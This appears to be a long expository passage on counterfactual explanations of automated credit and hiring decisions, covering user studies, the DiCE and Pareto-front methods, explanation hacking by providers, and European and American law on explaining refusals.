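In *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems*, Bove (2023) tested whether showing people more than one counterfactual helps. In a Paris laboratory, 109 people without expertise in AI or finance read about Swann, a freelance graphic designer whose loan application a model had rejected. One group saw a single counterfactual. A second group saw 23, each changing at most two features. A third saw the same 23 with tools for comparing them, such as filters and a rating of how feasible each change was.

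| | One | 23 | 23 with comparison tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 7) | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.0 |
| Satisfaction | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Both groups with 23 counterfactuals understood significantly more than the group with one. The seven questions were about a counterfactual that everybody had seen, so the larger sets did not contain more of the answers. Seeing many counterfactuals probably taught people how to read one. In the group with one counterfactual, 21 of the 35 people also explained the refusal partly by things the counterfactual did not mention, such as the lack of a savings account, compared with 15 and 11 in the other groups.

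The results for satisfaction are weaker. The published version, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, reports in its abstract that the larger sets improved both understanding and satisfaction. In the thesis, however, only the larger sets shown with the comparison tools led to significantly higher satisfaction than one counterfactual.

The larger sets caused a new misunderstanding. Fifteen people thought they could or should combine changes from different counterfactuals. One of them advised Swann to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, three changes that came from separate counterfactuals. With the invented lender, somebody who combined an income of £60,000 with seven years in the job would score 40, ten points more than necessary, when either change alone would have been enough. In a model where one change cancels out another,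 the combination could fail. Seventeen people in each of the groups with 23 counterfactuals complained that the explanations were complex, compared with nine in the group with one.

### How DiCE builds a varied set

Bove generated the 23 counterfactuals with DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. Running an ordinary search several times can return nearly the same counterfactual each time. DiCE instead searches for a whole set of k counterfactuals at once, c₁ to cₖ, by minimising

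(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that do not get the desired decision y. The penalty falls to zero once the model gives that decision a probability of about 73%. If it kept falling until the probability reached 100%, the search would produce counterfactuals with needlessly large changes.

The second term is the average distance from the person's real data x. DiCE divides each numerical change by the feature's MAD, as Wachter and colleagues do, but averages over the features instead of adding them up. The third term rewards variety. K is a square table of similarities, in which the entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). The entry is 1 for identical counterfactuals and approaches 0 as they move apart. For two counterfactuals at a distance d from each other, the determinant of this table is

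det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + d)²

The invented lender's applicant has an income of £40,000, two years in the job and one debt. Two counterfactuals that raise only the income, one to £60,000 and the other to £63,000, are similar. With population A's MADs, they differ by 0.3 MADs in one of three features, so d = 0.3/3 = 0.1 and the determinant is 1 − 1/1.1² = 0.17. A counterfactual that raises only the income, to £60,000, and one that raises only the years in the job, to seven, are dissimilar. They differ by 2 MADs in income and 2.5 in years, so d = 4.5/3 = 1.5 and the determinant is 1 − 1/2.5² = 0.84.

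The table adds two more pairs and gives the whole objective, using Mothilal and colleagues' weights, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. All the counterfactuals are valid, so the first term is left at zero. Lower totals are better.

| An income of £60,000 paired with | Determinant | Average distance from the applicant | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £63,000 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Income of £90,000 | 0.75 | 1.17 | −0.17 |
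| No debt and £52,000 | 0.61 | 0.70 | −0.26 |
| Seven years in the job | 0.84 | 0.75 | −0.47 |

With the determinant alone, adding an income of £90,000 to a first counterfactual of £60,000 would score higher than adding the option of clearing the debt and earning £52,000. The distance term corrects this, since an applicant who already knows that £60,000 is enough learns nothing from £90,000.

In larger sets, near-duplicates lower the determinant much more than they lower the average distance. Suppose the first two counterfactuals are the income of £60,000 and the seven years in the job. If the third is no debt and five years in the job, the determinant is 0.51. If the third is an income of £63,000, the determinant falls to 0.15, while the average distance between the three counterfactuals falls only from 1.22 to 1.07.

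The search starts from k random points and improves them together in up to 5,000 small steps. This tends to leave small, pointless changes, so DiCE then prunes each counterfactual by restoring the original values of slightly changed numerical features, one by one, as long as the decision stays favourable. If the search proposed an income of £61,000 and 2.1 years in the job, pruning would restore the two years, because the score would still be 30.5. Users can also limit a feature's range, forbid changes to it or give it a different weight.

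Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on neural networks for four data sets, with 500 people from each. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even in sets of ten. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, which had only five features, none of the simpler methods found more than six valid, distinct counterfactuals. DiCE's sets were much more varied, but their counterfactuals were further from the person's real data.

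A varied set of counterfactuals can reveal that a prediction depends on race. In one example from the COMPAS data, the model predicted that a black woman with ten earlier offences would reoffend. Three of her four counterfactuals changed her record, the charge or several features at once. The fourth changed only her race, which is direct evidence that the prediction depended on it.

To test whether such a set helps someone understand a model, the researchers used a simulated reader instead of people. It was a nearest-neighbour classifier trained only on the counterfactuals and the person's own data. With four counterfactuals from the Adult data, it predicted the model's favourable decisions on nearby cases better than LIME did. However, on most data sets it did about as well with counterfactuals from a search without the diversity term. Judging only by closeness also relies on the same assumption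 that misled people in VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment.

### Showing the Pareto front

Somebody has to choose how heavily DiCE weights distance and variety. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) observe that researchers work hard to justify their criteria for a good counterfactual but rarely defend how they combine those criteria. Laugel and colleagues see this as a reason to provide several counterfactuals, since different people need different things from an explanation.

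A method can avoid choosing weights for the standards in advance by looking for the Pareto front, the set of counterfactuals that no other counterfactual beats. One counterfactual beats another if it is at least as good on every standard and better on at least one. Dandl and colleagues describe a genetic algorithm that returns every unbeaten counterfactual it has found, so users can weigh the standards after seeing the options.

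*P²CE* (2026) uses three standards: the average change, the largest single change and the number of features changed. The next table applies them to the invented lender's four counterfactuals, but replaces the average change with the total, which gives the same order. In population B, incomes vary less and time in the job varies more.

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Population A: total, largest | On the front in A | Population B: total, largest | On the front in B |
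|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £60,000 | 1 | 2.0, 2.0 | Yes | 4.0, 4.0 | No |
| Seven years in the job | 1 | 2.5, 2.5 | No | 1.25, 1.25 | Yes |
| No debt and £52,000 | 2 | 2.2, 1.2 | Yes | 3.4, 2.4 | No |
| No debt and five years in the job | 2 | 2.5, 1.5 | No | 1.75, 1.0 | Yes |

In population A, both counterfactuals on the front include a higher income but no change in work history, while in population B both include more time in the job but no change in income. The distance measure therefore still determines whether income or work history appears to be the obstacle, even when an applicant receives the whole front. The applicant might wrongly assume that the front covers every sensible option.

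An exact front can be slow to compute. On one data set with a neural network, MAPOCAM, which guarantees an exact front, took 100 seconds, while *P²CE*'s search took less than one second but found slightly worse options overall. A front can also be large. Stefanowski describes a procedure that pools counterfactuals from several algorithms and shows users the whole front if it is small, but otherwise selects one counterfactual from it. In *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024), removing the invalid, unactionable and beaten counterfactuals before this selection shrank the pool by 88% on average.

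The paper describes this as a reduction without loss of quality. That is true for somebody who wants recourse and accepts the standards, but the discarded counterfactuals may include the evidence of discrimination. For example, the woman with an income of £60,000, from whom the lender deducts ten points for her sex, could get the loan by earning £80,000, a change of 2 MADs. If the lender's distance measure counts a change of sex as 4, the income counterfactual has a smaller total change and a smaller largest change, and it changes the same number of features, so the counterfactual about her sex is discarded. A rule that counterfactuals must be actionable would have removed it anyway.

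### Letting the affected person ask

Huang and Grote propose that the affected person should choose the counterfactuals by asking the model a limited number of questions. Their main example is Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after an algorithm took account of his personality test. He had bipolar disorder, and the case led to a discrimination lawsuit. An explanation chosen for him might be true but useless, such as that he would have got the job if he had a PhD. Under their proposal, Behm could instead ask whether a higher score on the personality test would have got him the job, and then whether being of a different race would have.

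One argument for giving people several counterfactuals is that a single one is unlikely to help with both recourse and contesting a decision. Recourse depends on features that people can change, whereas contesting a decision usually depends on features that should not have mattered, such as race or age.

Asking the provider for a complete set does not solve this. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking every combination of such features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. With two possible values per feature, three features give seven combinations to check and ten give 1,023. This seems a weaker objection than Huang and Grote suggest, because a computer can test 1,023 records quickly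 and report only those that reverse the decision. But the provider would run the test, and it has a reason to leave out some results.

Useful evidence also varies from person to person. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition had not affected his work, but another applicant with the same test score might not have such reports. Huang and Grote conclude that the person affected is best placed to choose the questions. They also think people should be able to use any counterfactual that exposes an improper reason, even if it is not the nearest one. For example, if an applicant would have got the job with one more year of experience, but would also have got it if they were white, they can contest the decision on the second ground.

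Huang and Grote raise a serious objection to their own proposal: people may not know what to ask. They compare this to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows every fact about their own life but not which one matters. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder, but may not have realised that it was relevant to the personality test. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a summary of the features the model generally relies on most, and above all the help of case workers who know the law, the field and earlier cases. This would make counterfactuals far more expensive, when part of their appeal was that they were cheap and automatic. Asking questions about the model is also an inefficient way to find a mistake in one's record, so Huang and Grote recommend that the provider show people their data and ask them to confirm it.

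*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that control over the counterfactuals can be a burden. For half an hour, 64 students, mostly from technical subjects, explored a model with five unnamed features, only three of which affected its decisions. They could request new counterfactuals, ten at a time, as often as they liked. One group could use sliders to make changes to a feature more or less likely, or to exclude it. The program set the sliders at random for a second group, and they stayed fixed for a third.

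| | Fixed | Random | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Amount of exploration | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

People with control explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they understood no more and found the task more frustrating. All three groups scored well, which left little room for improvement. The students were also controlling a search program, not testing changes of their own. Huang and Grote expect questions to help because people know their own circumstances, but this experiment couldn't test that because its features were called A to E and had no meaning to the students. Still, the results make it doubtful that sliders alone would help many applicants.

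### What many answers give away

Each counterfactual also reveals something about the model. Suppose an applicant receives three from the invented lender and guesses that its formula is linear. Raising her income by £20,000, to £60,000, works as well as adding five years in the job, to reach seven, so each year is worth £4,000. Seven years with a debt works as well as five years without one, so a debt cancels out two years, or £8,000. The applicant now knows the lender's whole rule: it approves anybody whose income, plus £4,000 for each year in the job and minus £8,000 for each debt, is at least £60,000.

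Applicants who can question the lender freely can work out the same rule even if the lender answers only "approve" or "refuse". An applicant refused at £40,000 who knows that £80,000 would be enough can ask about £60,000 and then keep halving the gap. Six questions locate the threshold to within £625. Larger models take many more questions to copy, but applicants can pool their answers, so limiting each person's questions may not protect the lender.

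Other people's privacy is also at risk. Algorithms such as WIT return a real case unchanged, so a set of such counterfactuals would be a list of other customers' records. Huang and Grote note that a person may also be able to infer sensitive information by asking repeated questions. Researchers are developing protections, but these work only if the number of questions is limited. People are more likely to find the evidence they need if they can ask more, and Huang and Grote would settle this trade-off according to what is at stake in each kind of decision. They also worry that privileged people would be better at using what they learn to game the model, which could deepen inequality.

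### How much control the reader gains

Giving people more counterfactuals protects them better against accidental omissions than against deliberate ones. In the German credit example, four of the ten best counterfactuals for the woman who was refused changed her sex. If the bank sent her one of the ten at random, it would leave out her sex 60% of the time. If it sent three, that would fall to about 17%. But a bank that wanted to hide the role of her sex could send her the six that left it unchanged.

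Even with DiCE's diversity term, the provider still sets the distance measure, the features that may change, the size of the set and the weights. If it forbids changes to sex, DiCE will return counterfactuals that vary in other features but never in sex. Such a set may mislead people more than a single counterfactual would, because its variety makes it look complete. Using a Pareto front removes the need for weights, but the provider still chooses the standards and the distance measure.

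Letting people put their own questions to the model removes more of the provider's choices than giving them a varied set of counterfactuals. A woman who suspects discrimination can run the auditor's test herself by submitting her own record with only her sex changed. If the decision changes, she has her evidence after one question. For somebody who wants recourse and has no particular suspicion, a varied set is probably more useful, since finding the easiest route by trial and error could take many questions.

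The provider would still run the system that answers, so it could answer with a different model from the one that made the decision, unless it had committed to a model beforehand. It would also decide how many questions people may ask and which fields they may edit. If the form let applicants change their income but not their sex, they could not test for sex discrimination, however many questions they asked.

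## European and American law on explaining automated refusals

Some providers choose their explanations under laws that require them to explain refusals. European law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and since the 1970s American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the court papers as CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy.

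Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, cover such cases. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows them, the person can usually demand that a human step in and contest the decision themselves. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

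CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that the details were a trade secret. In 2019 a federal court found that the company had not explained enough, because it had told CK little more than that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce this ruling, then decided that the company had complied, although it had supplied no new information. CK challenged that decision too, and Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to establish what the company had to tell her.

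The expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. With this information, CK could have worked out every counterfactual explanation of her score herself, leaving the company no choice over which ones she saw. The expert also asked for a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the information. She had good reason to check, because the score the company had sent her indicated very good credit standing.

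The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. This settled a long dispute. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) had found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR and expected that the Court would have to decide what the law requires.

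A company must now describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the Vienna court confirms that CK's real profile differed from the result the company sent her, the company must explain the difference. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the financial services trade association about the ruling.

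### Which variation the provider may choose

One paragraph of the judgment comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU wrote that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. In its press release, the CJEU wrote that such information "could in particular be appropriate". The judges allow this kind of explanation but do not require it or specify which variation the company should describe.

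The expert had named date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data involved. If CK's score depended on all three, Dun & Bradstreet could tell her how a different address would have affected it without mentioning her sex. Under the same paragraph, the invented lender could send any of its four counterfactuals.

The provider can also choose what counts as a different result. The judges give a credit profile as an example of a result, but in CK's case Dun & Bradstreet calculated the profile and another company refused the phone contract. Dun & Bradstreet could describe a change that would have improved her score without getting her the contract she wanted. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make this distinction between a score and a decision.

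The ruling limits this freedom by requiring that the person be able to understand which of their data the company used. A counterfactual mentions only the features that change, so the safest reading is that a lender should also send a list of the features it used. Such a list would show CK whether the company had used her sex, but not whether her sex had affected the decision. A national court might still accept the counterfactual alone, because the CJEU left that judgement to the Vienna court.

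### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people another right to an explanation when a decision based on a "high-risk" AI system significantly harms them. The organisation that uses the system must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, this right applies even if a human makes the final decision, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions. "Main elements" suggests a list of important reasons more than a counterfactual, but the article gives no method for selecting them.

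The EU AI Act originally set the article's start date at 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU complicated this by publishing the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act still became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply to the uses listed in its Annex III until 2 December 2027. Assessing creditworthiness is one of these uses, as the law firm Cobalt notes.

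Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the timeline does not list among the postponed parts, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules for classifying those systems do not apply yet. A refused borrower will therefore probably struggle to rely on the article before December 2027.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

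In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require lenders to state specific reasons when they refuse credit. Barocas and colleagues compare these "principal reasons" with counterfactual explanations. Lenders must give their actual reasons and include every principal one, but neither the Act nor the regulation clearly defines "principal". Lenders usually give no more than four reasons. The regulation's sample form lists reasons such as "length of employment", and lenders need not say whether the employment was too short or how much longer would have been enough.

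An official interpretation from 1985 suggests two ways to pick the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed, or with the average of all applicants. Either way, it reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. The table applies both methods to the invented lender's applicant, using invented averages.

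| | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 23 | 3 | 26 | 6 |
| Years in job | 4 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Open debts | −4 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The applicant's main problem is a short time in the job when compared with people who barely passed, but income when compared with all applicants. The lender may use either method or a different one, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms necessarily use these two.

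Even so, principal reasons can reveal discrimination that a counterfactual leaves out. Suppose again that the lender takes ten points off every woman's score, and that half of its applicants are women, so the average deduction is five. Compared with the average for all applicants, the refused woman with an income of £60,000, two years in the job and one debt scores four points higher on income, but two lower on years in the job, two lower on debts and five lower on sex. Her sex is therefore the first reason, and her income is not a reason. The lender could still send her the counterfactual about earning £80,000.

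A lender that followed the rule in this case would admit to illegal discrimination in its own letter, so few would do it knowingly. And if a lender discriminated through a related feature, the letter would name that feature, which would seem harmless.

Both methods rely on each factor having its own points, as in a simple formula. A neural network has no such points, so the lender must first choose how to divide the score among the features. Bordt and colleagues stress that there is no mathematically unique way to do this. They explained one prediction from the Adult data with four methods, including SHAP and a version of DiCE that rates features, and got four different accounts of which features mattered.

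The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator for consumer lending, published two circulars on complex models. The CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if they use complex algorithms. The CFPB (2023) then told lenders not to tick a reason on the sample form unless it accurately describes the refusal.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, and they remain on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the notice quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, but the bureau will not rely on the documents while it reviews them. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders with complex models still have to give specific reasons. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, has advised lawyers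 on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

### Hidden assumptions and the autonomy paradox

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactuals and principal reasons share a weakness, which is that both disclose only a few features. Such explanations are useful only under assumptions that lenders rarely defend, including that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, and that the training data alone can put different features on a common scale. The invented applicant who changes jobs to earn £60,000, and the two populations with different nearest counterfactuals, show how each assumption can fail.

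Another assumption is that the loan is the only thing at stake. Someone about to take a new job for its better health insurance is unlikely to turn it down just because a lender's letter mentions length of employment. A higher income improves much else in a person's life, so it may be worth pursuing even if another change would secure the loan sooner.

The explanations also assume that the model stays the same while the applicant follows the advice, and that moving towards the recommended value always helps. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed five or more. Someone who takes "length of employment" as advice to stay longer could stay past the favoured range.

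Explanations usually treat the outcome as yes or no, but a lender also sets an interest rate. A borrower may learn how to qualify for an expensive loan without realising that a cheaper one would require quite different changes. The lender chooses which rate to explain and could choose the most profitable one. Barocas and colleagues use this example to show how much unchecked power a partial explanation gives the decision maker.

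They also describe a paradox. Explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. But the lender has to choose what to leave out, so it ends up deciding what is good for the applicant to know. To decide well, it would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade the applicant's privacy, which is itself part of autonomy.

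Barocas and colleagues accept that people sometimes gain control by giving up information, for example when they hire a lawyer. But a lawyer, unlike a lender, has a legal duty to act in the client's interest. They suggest considering such a duty for companies that explain their decisions. This might work for recourse, since a lender also gains when a customer becomes a good risk. It would be much harder to apply when an applicant wants to contest a refusal, because the lender would have to select the best evidence against itself.

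### Conflicting interests and explanation hacking

Bordt and colleagues center their argument on the distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings (also used by Goethals and colleagues). They consider explanations produced after a decision "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial settings, where the provider and the recipient have opposing interests.

Bordt and colleagues start from the legal purpose of explanations, which is to let people trust a system, contest its decisions or do better next time. An explanation must be correct to serve any of these aims. People build trust in each other over repeated exchanges, because someone who gives false explanations eventually loses it. A refused applicant often deals with a bank only once, so the bank has less to lose by giving a false explanation. The bank can also influence the explanation by choosing the explanation method, its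 settings, the exact shape of the decision boundary and, for some methods, the data used for comparison. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outsider cannot hold the bank to a single true reason, because none exists.

With counterfactual explanations, the law's aims fail because the provider chooses which true ones to give, so a rule against false explanations would not help.

Bordt and colleagues would rather test decisions directly than test explanations. Where society is unwilling to leave the provider any discretion, they would forbid opaque models and require ones that people can understand. An understandable model would not be enough by itself. The invented lender's formula has three terms and anybody can follow it, but the lender can still choose which counterfactual to send unless it also discloses the formula.

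Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, object in particular to explanations chosen to offer recourse. They imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The applicant would have received the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more. Age weighed most in the decision, and the counterfactual about age is the nearest, but a bank that favours practical advice will send the one about debt and income.

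That letter makes the applicant look responsible for the refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare it to a landlord's explanation of a fire in a building that burned quickly because its materials broke the fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had put fountains along the walls instead of books and furniture.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the underlying practice explanation hacking, after "p-hacking", in which researchers keep adjusting their data or analysis until a result looks statistically significant. A company that can generate thousands of counterfactuals can likewise search until it finds one that suits it, and can give a different one to each audience. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think this kind of search is a problem only for counterfactuals, but *X Hacking* used an automated search to find accurate models with convenient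 SHAP values, which suggests that the problem is more general.

Their remedy is to put understanding first. Every refusal should come with an explanation of the core reasons, even if the person cannot act on them, and advice on what to change should be labelled as a recommendation. They answer the objection that every valid counterfactual is a true reason by saying that some reasons matter more than others. They also want developers to register their assumptions and methods in advance and keep to them.

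The core reasons are hard to identify. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that they have no method for identifying them and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool. Even in the invented lender's formula, the most important feature could be the one that falls furthest below the average or the one that reverses the decision with the smallest change. Both depend on a comparison that somebody has to choose.

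They also oppose interfaces that let people flip through counterfactuals in real time, which seems to rule out the questioning that Huang and Grote propose. The comparison with p-hacking is weaker when the applicant does the searching. An applicant looking for evidence of discrimination is as motivated as a bank looking for a harmless explanation, but the bank hides the other explanations. If changing only the applicant's race reverses the decision, that is evidence of discrimination however long the applicant looked for it.

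### What can be said for counterfactuals

Counterfactuals have practical advantages that the critics' alternatives often lack. Barocas and colleagues write that they are popular because they work with models of any complexity, give concrete instructions, and let firms automate explanations while keeping the full model secret. A small lender can generate them with a free program, while a court-appointed expert or a case worker for each refusal would cost far more.

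A counterfactual is also specific enough to check. The Vienna court worried that a right to information would be useless if companies could supply false information undetected. CK could not test the company's statement that her data had equal weight. If the company had told her that a particular change would have improved her score, she could have made that change, where possible, and asked for a new assessment.

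Acting on a counterfactual can take years, however, and the model may change in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the changes gets the loan whatever the model then in use decides. This would make false or short-lived advice expensive for the lender. But a lender that feared its next model would be stricter would also have a reason to ask for larger changes than its present model requires.

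Acting on a counterfactual can show only that it is valid. The 65-year-old who pays off $50,000 of debt, earns $20,000 more and gets the loan has confirmed the bank's letter, but still does not know that age counted most.

The argument from trade secrets has also been weaker in Europe since the CJEU's ruling. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. A company may still be justified in sending the applicant a short explanation to protect its trade secrets, but not in hiding from the authority how it selected that explanation.

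### What the law requires of the selection

None of these laws fixes how a provider must choose among valid counterfactuals.

| | Fixed selection rule | Disclosure of alternatives | Access to check the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | None | None | Data protection authorities and courts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | None | None in the article itself |
| Regulation B | None, but two suggested methods | All principal reasons, but no counterfactuals | None in the rules on notices |

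Regulation B comes closest to a rule for selecting explanations because it forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason. But this protection depends on the definition of "principal", which lenders largely supply themselves. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require, at a minimum, that decision makers disclose how they generate their explanations. None of the three provisions expressly requires this. The GDPR requires a company to explain the procedure behind the decision, which is different from the procedure that selected the explanation. None of the provisions imposes the kind of common technical standard that Hinns and colleagues recommend.

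The GDPR is strongest on access, because it lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their tasks, which could include the model, the search settings and the ranking rule. Applicants, journalists and independent auditors do not have this power and depend on an authority or a court to act for them. Court action can take years, and in CK's case more than five passed between the Austrian federal court's ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling.

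An authority would also have to ask for the counterfactuals that the lender found but did not send, or for enough access to run the search itself.
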